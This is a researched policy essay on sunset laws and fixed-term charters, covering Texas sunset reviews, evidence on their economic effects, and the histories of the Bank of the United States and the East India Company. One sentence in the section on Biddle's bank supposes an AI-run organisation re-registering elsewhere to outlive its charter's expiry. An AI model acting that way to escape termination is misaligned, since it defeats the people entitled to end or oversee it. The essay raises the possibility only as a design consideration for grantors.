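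Outright abolition seems to have become rarer. In 2001 the commission reported that Texas had abolished 44 agencies and consolidated another 11. The combined total has since risen from 55 to 96, mostly through transfers and mergers. The number abolished outright is now 42, so the commission must have reclassified some cases.

The commission estimates that its reviews have produced $1.1 billion in savings and extra revenue since 1985, or $17 for every dollar of its own budget. These figures are largely forecasts made when a law passes, and a few large items can dominate them. For example, the commission expects the changes from the 2025 session to save a net $135 million over five years, but its staff attribute more than $147 million to a single change, shorter waits for places on prison rehabilitation programmes. If the total includes that item, the other changes combined would have a net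 cost.

The claimed return has also fallen. In 2001 the commission put it at $42.50 per dollar. Taken at face value, the two sets of figures imply that reviews since then have returned roughly $8 per dollar. That would still be a bargain, and one would expect a decline if the first reviews dealt with the most obvious waste.

### What ended with the Texas Lottery Commission

On 1 September 2025 Texas abolished its 32-year-old Lottery Commission. Most of the commission's nearly 300 employees kept the same jobs in the same office, supporting the same games, according to The Texas Tribune's *Spared from dissolution, Texas Lottery gets a second chance under new management* (2025). They now worked for the Department of Licensing and Regulation, the agency that would have absorbed the plumbing board.

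The commission was in trouble over two large jackpots. In 2023 one group had won $95 million by buying 99% of the 26 million possible combinations in a draw, with help from shops linked to companies that sold tickets online. Legislators accused the commission of ignoring money laundering and illegal sales. The sunset reviewers found that it had often been passive in critical functions and had no clear vision for its future. The legislature declined to pass a sunset bill for the commission and instead passed a separate act that transferred the commission's work, rules and past decisions to the department.

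Representative Brent Money, who called the lottery the "most regressive tax" in Texas, went further and proposed ending the lottery itself. The House rejected his amendment 71 to 58 and then passed the bill 110 to 29, according to The Texas Tribune's *Legislature clears the way for Texas Lottery to continue* (2025). Legislators who wanted to keep the lottery mainly cited the money it raised for schools, about $1.4 billion in the first 11 months of that financial year.

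So the state abolished the commission but kept the activity it had been set up to run. Whether that was a real check depends on what was wrong. If the problem was lax management, the act did a good deal to address it. Several top officials had already resigned, and the act added annual state audits, tighter limits on bulk buying and criminal penalties for selling tickets online through couriers. But abolishing the commission made no difference if the problem was, as Money's supporters argued, that the state makes money from gambling by poor people.

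Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 3070*, the lottery will now end on 1 September 2029 unless legislators continue it. But the act limits the staff review before that date to such matters as whether the department can run the lottery honestly and is the right agency to do so. The reviewers may not assess whether Texas should have a lottery. Legislators can still debate that question, but without a staff evaluation. Schools will probably still want the lottery money.

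### How many agencies ended, and which ones

In 1981 Common Cause surveyed the officials who ran sunset reviews. Stephens (1982), in *The Status of Sunset in the States*, reported answers from all 35 states that she counted as having sunset laws. Those states had carried out nearly 1,500 reviews. Where the outcome was known, legislatures had ended almost one in five of the bodies reviewed, modified one in three and renewed fewer than half with little or no change.

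Daniels reports 271 terminations in those first six years and 325 in total by January 1989, which leaves only 54 for the following seven years. The two totals come from different surveys, so part of the drop may be due to differences between the surveys, but other figures also suggest a decline. In Stephens's data, the share of reviews that ended in termination fell from 25% in 1977 to 17% in 1981. McNeely's *Is the sun setting on the Texas sunset law?* cites a National Conference of State Legislatures figure that puts the share at about 13% for 1976 to 1989 as a whole.

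The first agencies to close were the easy cases. Most of the bodies that ended by 1982 were regulatory, and some had already stopped working. Mississippi scheduled 16 agencies for review in 1980 and found that only one was functioning. Removing the other 15 from the statute book was sensible, but we can learn little from it about whether a sunset review can close an agency that has staff, clients and allies.

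The results still depend heavily on which bodies are reviewed. Baugus and Bose (2015), in *Sunset Legislation in the States*, collected 505 reviews from 11 states, nearly all between 2005 and 2014. States ended 104 of the boards or laws they reviewed, or 21%. However, 79 of those terminations were in Ohio, which reviews an unusual number of small boards and temporary committees. The other ten states ended about 11% of the boards or laws they reviewed.

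When a state abolishes a licensing board, it often keeps the restriction the board enforced. Maryland abolished its State Board of Electrologists, who remove hair with electric current, because it had too few licence holders to support a separate board, then set up an electrology committee under the State Board of Nursing. States have terminated hundreds of boards and agencies but have rarely stopped licensing an occupation altogether. Thornton and Timmons (2015), in *The de-licensing of occupations in the United States*, found just eight cases by legislative action in 40 years, and efforts to bring the licence back soon followed in four of them, according to a summary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

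Texas has done better more recently. In the two legislative sessions before 2025, sunset reviews led it to scrap 68 types of licence, registration and permit in low-risk fields, including those for guard dog trainers and cemetery brokers. More than 100,000 people and businesses held them.

### How reviews fail

South Carolina repealed its sunset review law in 1998 after the legislature found that the reviews cost far more than they brought in. Over about 20 years, the state's auditors had carried out 117 reviews and recommended ending 15 programmes or agencies. The state ended two, both minor, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006).

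Budget savings can understate the benefit of these reviews. Many licensing boards are funded by fees, so closing one saves the state little, and any gain goes to customers through lower prices. But legislators did not act on 13 of the 15 recommendations, which would be a poor result even if the reviews had cost nothing. Evaluations of sunset programmes should therefore compare what reviewers recommend with what the legislature does, because a large gap suggests that better audits will not help much.

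Lobbying by the regulated trade, an example of Olson's problem of the organised few, is one reason for such gaps. In the Common Cause survey, 70% of states said a typical hearing drew 25 people or fewer, and a third of respondents heard only from licensed professionals. Officials named pressure from professional associations as the main reason legislators rejected reviewers' advice.

In North Carolina, the professions defeated the review system itself. The state's sunset commission was due to review the boards that oversaw lawyers and doctors in 1981, and both professions disliked its recommendations. Legislators stripped the commission of its staff and repealed automatic termination. Some also complained about the commission's cost and the time it took, but Colorado and Maryland had similar complaints and lobbying and amended their laws instead.

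Lobbyists can also exploit a review, because an agency survives only if its sunset bill passes. In 1993 they used the review of Texas's insurance regulator to try to undo changes that Governor Ann Richards's appointees were making. Richards, a reformer, called the process "the lobbyists' full-employment act" and backed an attempt to abolish the sunset commission, but the commission narrowly survived. When the state's utility regulator came up for review, the fight spread to whether to deregulate telephone companies. Sugar growers use the farm bill in much the same way.

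Sunset reviews also tend to abolish small agencies and renew large ones. Common Cause had advised states to begin with regulatory boards, which were small enough to practise on and received little scrutiny in the normal budget process. Many states never went much beyond these boards. The agencies that Texas had terminated by the early 1990s were mostly minor. Washington State's original process concentrated on minor or inactive programmes, so most of its studies had little impact. Because a count of terminations doesn't show the size of the agencies abolished, their staff and budgets would be more informative.

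Legislatures are unlikely to close a large agency such as the prison system, so reviews of large agencies have to focus on performance, which reviewers often cannot measure. Almost half the states in the 1982 survey said they lacked adequate information on what agencies achieved. Washington later changed its law to address this. According to the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Committee's *Guide to sunset reviews*, an agency with an end date must now choose performance measures and plan how to collect data within a year of the law taking effect, and new agencies get at least seven years before they expire. Other states could copy this at little expense, and it would help them because reviewers cannot go back after 12 years and collect data that an agency never kept.

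The last common failure is routine renewal. In 1977, Alabama's House voted on more than 200 agencies in three hours, which left less than a minute for each, too little to weigh its case. The House did much the same the next year. A high renewal rate is weaker evidence of routine renewal, since most agencies may deserve to continue. The evidence is stronger when legislators condemn an agency and then renew it with few changes.

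In 1974 Congress created the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates trading in contracts for future delivery of goods such as wheat and oil, and gave it a four-year term. Senator Patrick Leahy wanted its renewal to serve as a model for sunset reviews. McKinley's *Sunrises without Sunsets* describes what happened when the term ended in 1978. Senator Thomas Eagleton called the agency "the most messed-up agency in the Government, bar none", and federal auditors proposed moving many of its functions to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Congress renewed it for another four years, virtually intact. At the next deadline, in 1982, hardly anyone discussed closing it. That fits Carpenter and Lewis's finding that an agency's risk of being closed peaks about five years after it starts work, though it is only one case.

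### Reform under threat of termination

Defenders of sunset reviews say that critics are wrong to judge them by the number of agencies terminated, because a review that improves an agency has also succeeded. Common Cause always described automatic termination as an "action-forcing" mechanism, a way to make legislators examine agencies they would otherwise ignore because passing new laws wins more credit than checking old ones. Bruce Babbitt, then governor of Arizona, said that for every agency the process ended, five were "radically revised in a knockdown drag-out fight".

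Sunset reviews can improve agencies without abolishing them. In 1979 the *Miami Herald* found that Florida's medical board was failing to discipline irresponsible doctors. A sunset review confirmed serious problems, and legislators tightened the board's procedures. Abolishing the board would have helped no one. When Texas reviewed its alcohol regulator in 2018–19, the state was still working from a 1935 law. It cut the number of licences and permits from 75 to 36. A third of the states in the 1982 survey had also seen agencies "cleaning shop" before a review began.

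That survey relied on sources with a stake in the policy, though. Common Cause had invented it, and most of the people who answered ran the reviews. "Modified" can also mean anything from a complete overhaul to an extra seat on a board. It is harder still to tell whether the threat of termination adds anything to an ordinary audit. In a 2001 survey, 16 states reported that their sunset process had ended or gone dormant. Eight of them had replaced it with another kind of legislative review, so many legislators thought they could do without the threat.

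The threat of closure also has to be believable. An agency that expects a safety net bill or a governor's order has less to fear from its expiry date, and a large agency may know that nobody would dare close it. Sunset clauses therefore work best for middle-sized agencies, such as the Texas Lottery Commission, that are important enough to be worth reforming but that the state could close or merge without a crisis.

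### Why Congress never passed a general sunset law

Members of Congress introduced more than 70 sunset bills in 1975 and 1976. The leading one, from Senator Edmund Muskie, a Democrat from Maine, would have ended federal programmes unless Congress reauthorised them at least every four years. It had 55 co-sponsors by September 1976, but Congress ran out of time to pass it. No general sunset bill has come closer to becoming law than a later version, which the Senate passed by 87 votes to 1 on 11 October 1978. Congress was due to adjourn three days later, and the House never acted on the bill.

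Senators voted 87 to 1 for the bill, but only after spending two years softening it. They lengthened the review cycle from four years to ten because committees worried about the workload. The bill exempted Social Security, Medicare, veterans' benefits, civil rights enforcement and interest on the national debt, so some of the largest federal programmes would never have come up for review. Voting in favour also carried little political risk, since the House had not acted and the session was nearly over.

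A more serious objection from supporters of existing programmes was that a sunset law would let a president end a programme by vetoing its renewal, or a minority of senators end it by prolonging debate, even if most members of Congress wanted to keep it. Senate leaders raised this fear in 1978, and Muskie responded by letting Congress fund a blocked programme for one more year. States had less reason to worry because many of their sunset laws applied mainly to small boards, whose accidental closure would not have caused a national emergency.

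Committees were also reluctant to give up control of their agendas. Howard Cannon, a chairman of the Senate Rules Committee, opposed automatic termination altogether. In 1980 the committee replaced Muskie's text with a version that ended no programme automatically and let committees choose what to review. The bill never reached the floor. Congress then focused on budget deficits for most of the next two decades.

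Representative Kevin Brady of Texas revived the idea in the late 1990s with a bill modelled on his state's law. A commission of eight members of Congress and four private citizens would review every agency at least once every 12 years, on a schedule the commission set. An agency would close within a year of its review unless Congress voted to keep it. The Justice Department advised in 1998 that this was unconstitutional, because the commission's timetable could end an agency created by statute without a new law. The Clinton administration opposed the bill. The Bush administration supported the general idea in 2002 but acknowledged that the constitutional problem remained.

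Texas avoids that problem because its legislature writes the expiry dates into law. Congress could do the same, but a veto or a filibuster could then end a programme that most of its members supported.

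## Judging whether sunset laws changed anything

Termination counts and savings totals don't show what would have happened without a sunset law. The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) treats Texas's estimated savings of $1.1 billion since 1985 as evidence that sunset provisions improve policy, but ordinary audits might have found some of the same savings. Agencies also end without sunset laws, as most of the federal agencies in Lewis's study did.

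Counting terminations can overstate a sunset law's effect when the boards terminated were already defunct, and understate it when the threat of termination prompted reform. Stephens called the count "the wrong yardstick of success", but her alternative evidence was largely opinion: officials in 23 of 35 states named greater efficiency and accountability as a main benefit.

### What a fair comparison needs

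A fair test compares states that adopted a sunset law with similar states that did not, using data from before and after adoption. Researchers also need a reason to think that whatever led some states to adopt the law did not separately affect the outcome.

Suppose output per person rises from $30,000 to $34,000 in a state that adopts a sunset law, and from $32,000 to $35,000 in similar states without one. The law seems to have added $4,000 if we look only at the adopting state, but to have lowered output by $1,000 if we compare the states only afterwards. A method called difference-in-differences subtracts the other states' $3,000 gain from the adopting state's $4,000 gain, which gives an effect of $1,000.

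That answer is right only if the adopting state would otherwise have gained the same $3,000 as the others. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption. Researchers can check whether the states followed similar trends before adoption, but not whether they would have continued to do so without the law. When states adopt at different times, the simplest version of the method uses early adopters as a comparison for later ones, which distorts the result if the law's effect is still growing. Newer "staggered" versions avoid this.

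Synthetic control is useful for studying a single state. As the Tax Policy Center's *The Synthetic Control Method* explains, researchers choose a weighted mix of other places that closely matches the state before the policy. A synthetic Tennessee might be 50% Kentucky, 30% Georgia and 20% Indiana. The estimated effect is the gap that opens between the real state and the mix after the policy begins. But that gap also includes the effects of anything else that happened only in that state.

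Researchers can judge whether a gap is unusually large by running placebo tests, in which they pretend that a policy began in a place or year where it did not. For *An Evaluation of Difference-in-Differences Methods Using Placebo Event Studies*, Coglianese and Fang (2026) ran more than 134,000 of these tests on state data, using 13 methods. No method performed best throughout, so using a sophisticated one is not enough reason to trust a result.

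### Spending

Waller (2009), in *The Expenditure Effects of Sunset Laws in State Governments*, used data on state spending and employment to study the 30 states that then had sunset programmes. He found that the programmes reduced state spending while increasing government services, and that the effect was strongest in states that review all their agencies. Waller attributes this to closer oversight by legislators rather than to closures, which supports the argument that a review can succeed without closing an agency.

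The result depends on how he adjusted for other differences between states. In his unadjusted comparison, which Baugus and Bose quote, states with sunset laws spent only slightly less than the rest, and the difference was not statistically significant. States were also trying other ways to control their budgets, such as tax and spending limits. Krol notes in *A Survey of the Impact of Budget Rules on State Taxation* that real state spending grew two and a half times as fast as population in the 1970s and four times as fast in the 1980s. Because spending was rising so quickly, a simple before-and-after comparison could make almost any budget rule look like a failure.

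Baugus and Bose suggest that efficient states may have been less likely to adopt sunset laws. If so, the laws could have made wasteful states as efficient as the others, and a later comparison would show no difference between states with and without them. But it would also show no difference if the laws did nothing and the two groups had been alike all along. Only data from before adoption can distinguish the two explanations.

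### Regulation

Sobel and Dove (2012), in *State Regulatory Review*, asked which review procedures go with less regulation. Their six measures were:

- a state's position in a *Forbes* ranking of regulatory climates
- spending on enforcement
- regulations challenged in the state supreme court
- regulations that the court overturned
- new rules issued in 2007
- new rules with an economic effect.

The two rule counts covered 28 states, and the other measures covered all 50. Sobel and Dove compared states at roughly one point in time. They used yes-or-no variables for 14 review procedures, including whether new rules had to have an expiry date.

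The study found that sunset provisions were the most effective procedure. In the main analysis, states that had them scored lower on all six measures. Three of the results were significant at the 5% level and the other three only at the 10% level. The estimated difference in the *Forbes* ranking was about nine places, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 16. A version of the study appeared in *Public Finance Review* as *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review* and reached the same conclusion.

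The six results are weaker evidence than they appear. The two rule counts are almost the same measure (their correlation is 0.95), and the two court measures have a correlation of 0.91. When Sobel and Dove used totals instead of figures per person and controlled for population, only three of the six results remained significant, although they conclude that the effect held in all their models. That version used 20 explanatory variables, which is a lot for 28 states. The court data also come from 1995 to 1998, but the information on review procedures comes from a 2010 report.

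A bigger problem is that a legislature that dislikes regulation might both require expiry dates and approve few rules. Its state would then have less regulation even if the expiry dates did nothing. Sobel and Dove argue that reverse causation cannot explain their findings, because heavily regulated states would be the ones to adopt strict reviews, which would make sunset provisions look ineffective. That argument does not account for legislatures' attitudes to regulation, and controlling for the 2008 Democratic vote share, as they do in some models, does so only partly.

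### Control over the executive

Baugus and Bose think sunset laws mainly help legislatures bargain with governors. After a legislature creates an agency, the governor runs it, and the agency tends to drift towards the governor's preferences. Most state legislators work part-time and know less about the agency than its staff. They could cut a whole department's budget to discipline one board, but few would believe the threat. An expiry date lets them threaten that board alone. The Texas senator Carl Parker said legislators have little chance of getting answers from an agency "unless your vote is essential to their continued operation".

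This account is plausible, but Baugus and Bose did not test it statistically. They first expected legislators to use reviews to extract donations and favours, and turned to the bargaining theory after finding little sign of that. Baugus, Bose and Jacob later found in *Get in line* (2021) that "hybrid" legislatures, a form of part-time legislature, are more prone to use sunset laws. That fits the theory, but it makes the studies of spending and regulation harder to interpret, because a state's type of legislature could affect those outcomes directly.

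If the bargaining theory is right, a sunset law could work without reducing spending or regulation. The test would be whether agencies' decisions moved closer to what legislators wanted. Whether that helps the public depends on whom the legislators listen to, and lobbyists often dominate sunset hearings.

### A 27% rise in output?

*An Iridescent Sunset* (Quandt and Jones, 2026) makes the most dramatic claim. It appeared in the *Journal of Regulatory Economics* in 2025, and Quandt and Jones released the data in April 2026. They used about 60 years of state data, starting in 1963, and distinguished agency-based sunsets, which put expiry dates on agencies, from rule-based sunsets, which put them on regulations. They treated Idaho separately because its governor's administration led the change there. According to CLEAR's *Case Study* page on Idaho, existing rules expired unless agencies chose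 to justify them again, which greatly reduced the volume of regulation.

Quandt's summary for the Archbridge Institute reports that adopting a sunset law was associated with a rise of about 27% in real output per person, or roughly $9,000, within ten years. The abstract published with the data gives 59.8%, or $14,000. Cicero Institute's *New Research* gives a range of 27% to 60% for agency-based sunsets. The estimate can double depending on the analysis, so it is very uncertain, even if each version is statistically significant. The two pairs of figures also imply different starting levels of output per person, about $33,000 and $23,000, so they probably come from different models or groups of states.

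Even the lower estimate is hard to believe. A 27% gain over ten years means about 2.4 percentage points of extra growth a year, since 1.024^10 is about 1.27. Output per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2% a year over the long run, so a sunset law would have more than doubled a typical state's growth rate. The 59.8% estimate, if it also covers ten years, implies 4.8 points a year.

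The claim looks even less likely at the national level. Suppose the 27% gain applied to all 35 states that Stephens counted as having sunset laws, and that those states produced 70% of national output, in proportion to their number. The laws would then have raised national output per person by about 19%. At 2% a year, the country grows by about 22% in a decade, so sunset laws would account for nearly all of that growth.

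The reviews were also small. In Stephens's survey, the median state reviewed ten agencies a year, and the median review took 500 hours of staff time. That is 5,000 hours a year, the work of two or three full-time employees. Texas's estimated savings come to little more than a dollar a year for each resident. That estimate leaves out any benefit to customers and businesses, but those benefits would have to be enormous to reach $9,000 a person.

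Quandt and Jones interpret the gain as a one-time reallocation of resources away from low-value agencies and rules. This could explain why the gains taper off about five years after adoption, but not their size. To raise output by 27% just by eliminating waste, a state must have been losing about 21% of its potential output. State governments' total spending in the late 1970s was only about a tenth of national output. Regulation can cost far more than governments spend on it, but most early reviews covered minor licensing boards.

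Other changes in the same period probably explain much of the result. Baugus and Bose's list of states with sunset laws includes Alaska, Louisiana, New Mexico, Oklahoma and Texas, all large energy producers. Oil prices more than doubled around 1979, just after many states had adopted the laws, and Alaska's main oil pipeline opened in 1977. Prices then fell through the early 1980s, about when the estimated gains would have tapered off for the first adopters. People and businesses were also moving to the South and West, and many states relaxed their banking rules. Quandt and Jones assume that states with and without sunset laws would otherwise have followed parallel trends, after adjusting for measured differences between them, so their estimate is sound only if those measures capture such changes. The data are public, so other researchers can rerun the analysis without the energy states.

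Good comparison states are also hard to find. Baugus and Bose list only Iowa, Massachusetts and North Dakota as states that have never had a sunset law. The Book of the States' *Summary of Sunset Legislation* names ten others that put expiry clauses in selected laws or programmes without adopting a sunset law in the usual sense. Whether a researcher counts those ten as adopters could change the result a lot.

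Quandt reports several of the weaknesses himself. Some groups of adopting states had small or even negative estimated effects. The average became "meaningfully smaller" when he and Jones excluded states without a good match, which suggests that a few states drive the largest estimates. Overall, the results are weak evidence that sunset laws helped growth at all, and almost no evidence that they raised output by a quarter.

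Ash, Morelli and Vannoni (2025), in *More Laws, More Growth*, found that more legislation tended to raise state output. To try to isolate changes in legislation that local economic conditions did not cause, they tracked how states borrow language from one another's laws. Their finding does not directly contradict the sunset research, since useful new laws can coexist with useless old boards, but it makes it harder to assume that having fewer laws produces growth.

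### Tennessee's expiring rules

The estimate for rule-based sunsets is more believable. Using synthetic control, Quandt and Jones found a robust gain only in Tennessee, of about $3,000 per person. The results for New Hampshire and Utah were positive but inconclusive, and Idaho's change was too recent to evaluate fully. Testing several states also makes a false positive more likely. If none of the laws in Tennessee, New Hampshire and Utah had any effect, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would still be about 14% (1 − 0.95^3).

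In Tennessee, every permanent rule expires on 30 June of the year after an agency files it unless the legislature passes a law to continue it, according to Ballotpedia's *Legislative oversight of executive agency rulemaking in Tennessee (2025)*. The Cicero Institute calls this design "uniquely stringent" and suggests that it explains the state's success.

In practice, Tennessee's legislature renews nearly all expiring rules at once. As amended, the Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 2132* (2026) keeps all the rules due to expire in June 2026, except three about charter schools, in force until someone repeals or replaces them. The bill became law, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 2043* (2026), and Plural's *SB 180* (2025) records a similar blanket extension the year before. Sobel and Dove cite earlier research which found that only one rule missed the annual extension between 2005 and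 2010. Colorado similarly postponed the expiry of a year's worth of rules from 20 departments in a single act in May 2026 (Colorado General Assembly, *Administrative Rule Review*, 2026).

A low expiry rate does not prove the system has no effect. Legislative committees review Tennessee's rules and can object to them, so agencies may drop or soften a rule before the annual vote. The Mercatus Center argues that expiry dates of a year or less are probably too short for anyone to assess a rule's effects, but that they give legislators the final word on whether it should take effect permanently. That makes Tennessee's system closer to an approval process for new rules than a periodic review.

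Tennessee's rules no longer have an expiry date once the legislature has extended them, which is a problem for the idea that the state gained by clearing out old rules. Beacon Center of Tennessee's *The Jungle of Red Tape* (2022) objects that approved rules can stay in force forever without review and that the state had accumulated more than 100,000 regulations. The first comprehensive review of them was still to come when the report was published. Tennessee reviews its agencies every few years, so the gain could have come from those reviews, but then it would not be evidence for expiring rules.

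The starting date is also in doubt. The Cicero Institute dates Tennessee's adoption to 1991, but Sobel and Dove date it to 1982. If 1982 is right, the synthetic Tennessee was matched to a state that had already been under the law for nine years. Other changes could also have contributed, such as the expansion of the state's car industry, which included General Motors starting to make Saturn cars there in 1990.

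### Who does the research

Many of these studies come from people or organisations with a stake in the answer. Quandt is chief economist at the Cicero Institute, which argues in *Sunset and Cost Benefit Analysis Reforms in the State Regulatory Process* that rules should expire automatically. Jones works for the company Vulcan Technologies. The Mercatus Center, which published Sobel and Dove's working paper and Baugus and Bose's study, has supported regulatory sunsets. Common Cause campaigned for the original sunset laws.

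This makes it more likely that favourable results get written up and publicised while null results do not, so independent researchers should repeat the main analyses before legislators rely on them. It doesn't show that any particular estimate is wrong, and Quandt and Jones released their data, which lets critics check their work.

### What would be persuasive

A state's economic output is a poor measure of whether a sunset law worked, because oil prices or a new factory can easily affect output far more than closing a few boards does. Researchers would learn more from outcomes that the agencies under review affect more directly, such as licence fees, the number of people entering an occupation, the prices customers pay and how quickly a board handles complaints.

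Researchers could also compare agencies within one state. Texas sets most review dates years ahead, so they could compare recently reviewed agencies with similar ones still waiting, all in the same economy and under the same governor. They should use the original schedule even if legislators later change it, since legislators might bring forward the review of an agency in trouble. A state starting a new programme could make the comparison more reliable by drawing the order of reviews by lot.

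A state could test whether the threat of termination adds anything to an audit by randomly assigning some agencies to a full sunset review and others to an equally thorough audit without an expiry date. If both groups improved equally, the state could keep the audits and drop the expiry dates, which risk closing agencies by accident. Few legislatures would agree to this test for a prison system, but some might accept it for small licensing boards.

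Without random assignment, researchers need another source of variation, and a good one is hard to find. Fagan and Bilgel (2015), in *Sunsets and federal lawmaking*, studied whether adding an expiry date helps a bill pass Congress. Legislators may add one because a bill is already in trouble, so simply comparing bills with and without expiry dates would be misleading. Fagan and Bilgel instead used the number of children a legislator has to predict the use of expiry dates. They estimated that an expiry date raises a bill's chance of passing by 60% on average, and by about 20% for the bills that had one. The method works only if the number of children affects a bill's chances in no other way, which is doubtful because it may be related to a legislator's age, seniority or party. The study supports the idea that expiry dates help win votes, but its figures deserve little confidence.

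Tennessee may soon offer researchers a better opportunity. The state's *Regulatory Freedom Act of 2026*, which takes effect in January 2027, requires a separate vote in both houses for many new rules that would cost businesses and other regulated parties more than $1 million over five years. Cheaper rules can still go through the annual blanket extension. Researchers could compare rules just above the threshold with those just below it, which should otherwise be similar, to see whether a separate vote leads legislators to reject more of them.

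There may be too few rules near the $1 million threshold for a precise answer. Agencies also prepare the cost estimates themselves, and although the act forbids them to split a rule to stay under the threshold, they could still choose favourable assumptions. A cluster of estimates just below the threshold would suggest that they were doing this because they expected a separate vote to be harder to win than a place in the annual bill.

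## Granting charters that run out

When Texas abolished its Lottery Commission, another state department took over the staff and the games. A corporation with a fixed-term charter is harder to replace because it is a legal person, which owns property, owes debts, employs people and can sue in its own name. Once its charter runs out, nobody is left to do these things unless the law has provided for it.

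Under English common law, when a corporation dissolved, its land went back to whoever had granted it, its other property went to the Crown, and all debts to and from it disappeared. In the nineteenth century, American courts began to treat a dissolved company's assets as a fund for its creditors and then its shareholders. Legislatures also added winding-up periods. Delaware, for example, now has in effect a narrow savings clause that keeps a dissolved company in existence for three years to settle lawsuits, sell its property and pay its debts, but not to continue its business.

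A government that grants a charter has to decide how long it will last and when it can be renewed, as well as how to handle winding up. The term must be long enough for investors to recover their money. If a canal takes five years to build and fifteen to pay for itself, nobody will finance it on a ten-year charter. Investment also tends to fall as the end of the term approaches, unless the charter promises compensation for unrecovered costs.

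Renewal conditions cover who may apply, how early they may do so, what they must pay and whether the terms can change. Parliament renewed the Bank of England's privileges several times in return for loans, and a government short of money may sell a renewal too early or too cheaply. The grantor also needs to decide whether it can alter the charter during its term. In the *Dartmouth College* case of 1819, the US Supreme Court ruled that a charter was a contract, which a state could not change on its own unless it had reserved the right to do so.

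### The first Bank of the United States

In 1791 Congress gave the Bank of the United States a 20-year charter, at the urging of Alexander Hamilton, the first Treasury secretary. The federal government supplied a fifth of its $10 million capital. The bank held the government's money, lent to the Treasury and issued notes that people accepted across the country.

Shareholders of the First Bank of the United States asked for a renewal of its charter in 1808. Albert Gallatin, the Treasury secretary, supported them, but many members of his own party had always thought the bank unconstitutional. Foreigners owned about 70% of its shares, though they had no vote in running it. The state banks, which had grown from a handful to about 90, wanted the government's deposits. In January 1811 the House shelved the renewal bill by 65 votes to 64. The Senate then tied 17 to 17, and Vice-President George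 Clinton cast the deciding vote against the bank.

The same votes would barely have been enough to pass a bill repealing a permanent charter, and President Madison, who had fought the bank in 1791 but had since come to accept it, could have vetoed it. Some members who were willing to let a charter expire would also have hesitated to revoke one.

The charter had no winding-up period. The bank asked for extra time to collect its loans, and Congress refused, partly on the ground that if it had no power to create a bank, it could not prolong one either. The shareholders handed the assets to trustees, who spent years collecting the loans. Stephen Girard, a rich Philadelphia merchant, bought the headquarters and opened his own bank there in 1812 with much of the old staff. The government's deposits went to state banks.

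War with Britain began 15 months after the first Bank of the United States lost its charter. The Treasury struggled to borrow and to move money around the country, and in 1814 most banks outside New England stopped exchanging their notes for coin. The war would have strained any banking system, so the lapse only partly explains these problems. Still, Congress chartered a second Bank of the United States in 1816, and Madison signed the bill.

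### The second bank and Jackson's veto

The second charter also ran for 20 years. The bank had capital of $35 million, again a fifth of it from the government, and paid $1.5 million for its privileges. The president appointed five of its 25 directors. This time Congress planned for the charter's expiry by letting the corporation use its name for two more years, but only to settle lawsuits and sell its property.

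The bank at first lent too freely, then called in loans and made the financial panic of 1819 worse. Under Nicholas Biddle, who became its president in 1823, it usefully limited how many notes state banks could print, which no other institution did. People paid taxes in these notes, and Biddle's bank collected them and presented them to the issuers for coin, so a state bank that printed too many soon ran short of coin. State bankers resented this.

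President Andrew Jackson began questioning the bank in 1829. The charter did not expire until March 1836, but Biddle applied for renewal in January 1832. Henry Clay, who was running against Jackson that year, had encouraged Biddle to think that a president seeking re-election would not dare refuse. The Senate passed a 15-year extension by 28 votes to 20 and the House by 107 to 85. Jackson vetoed it on 10 July.

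In his veto message, Jackson complained that the rich and powerful too often "bend the acts of government to their selfish purposes". He calculated that the bank's privileges were worth $17 million, and objected that Congress was selling them to the existing shareholders for $3 million, in instalments, without letting anyone else bid. The Senate voted 22 to 19 to override him, well short of the two-thirds it needed.

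The expiry date was decisive, because both houses wanted the bank to continue and would never have repealed its charter. Once the bank needed a renewal, a president backed by just over a third of one house could end it. Senators raised the same danger when they debated Muskie's sunset bill in 1978.

### How the bank fought for its life

A corporation whose charter has an end date has good reason to spend money on winning a renewal, and a bank can also use its loans to win support. More than 50 members of Congress borrowed from Biddle's bank in 1831. The bank lent about $50,000 to the owners of a New York newspaper, the *Courier and Enquirer*, which switched from opposing the bank to supporting it. Senator Daniel Webster, one of the bank's leading defenders in Congress, was also its paid lawyer. In December 1833, during the fight over the bank, he wrote to Biddle to point out that it had not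 renewed his retainer.

By then Jackson had won re-election and started placing the government's deposits in state banks. Biddle responded by cutting lending sharply. Some of this was prudent for a bank that was losing its largest depositor, but Biddle also wanted the public to feel the effects. He wrote privately that "nothing but the evidence of suffering abroad will produce any effect in Congress", meaning suffering out in the country. Businesses failed, merchants who had supported him demanded that he stop, and in April 1834 the House voted 134 to 82 against renewing the bank's charter.

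Just before the federal charter ended, Pennsylvania gave Biddle's bank a 30-year state charter, and it carried on with the same president and headquarters. The bank no longer had a federal charter or federal deposits, but the expiry had not closed the business, which failed in 1841 after speculating heavily in cotton. A grantor who wants the whole organisation to end must therefore consider who else could charter it, including when the organisation is run by AI and could register elsewhere.

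### A danger removed or a safeguard lost?

Jackson's supporters thought he had removed a private power that no voter controlled. The best evidence for their view is that Biddle made credit scarce across the country to influence a vote. The bank had often used its power well, but that is a weak defense because nothing in its charter required it to.

The bank's defenders point out that the number of state banks more than doubled between 1829 and 1837, prices rose quickly, and a severe panic began in 1837. Earlier historians blamed Jackson for removing the restraint on state banks. In 1969, the economic historian Peter Temin argued instead that silver from abroad caused most of the inflation and that tighter credit from the Bank of England helped set off the panic. Other economists put more weight on Jackson's policies. The panic is therefore weak evidence about how much harm came from losing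 the bank, but the country did lose an institution that could restrain other banks and help them in a crisis.

Supporters and opponents of rechartering the Bank of the United States both had a point, but the charter made it hard to act on both. It gave public functions to one private corporation, so refusing to renew the charter meant losing those functions too. Congress could have decided before the deadline who else would hold the government's money and keep state banks in check, but it had no such plan in 1811 or 1832.

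The United States did not create another central bank until 1913. Congress gave the 12 regional Federal Reserve banks 20-year charters, then made them perpetual in 1927. The original charters would have run out in 1934, during the Depression, when a fight over renewal could have done a lot of damage.

### Shrinking the East India Company

Parliament used renewals to take powers from the East India Company one at a time. Elizabeth I granted the company a 15-year monopoly of English trade with Asia in 1600. Later governments extended its privileges repeatedly, often in return for loans or payments, and by the late 1760s it was ruling Bengal as well as trading there. From 1793 Parliament reviewed its position every 20 years:

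- In 1793 the company kept its monopoly but had to carry a limited quantity of other merchants' goods.
- In 1813 Parliament opened trade with India to other British merchants, leaving the company its monopoly of tea and the China trade.
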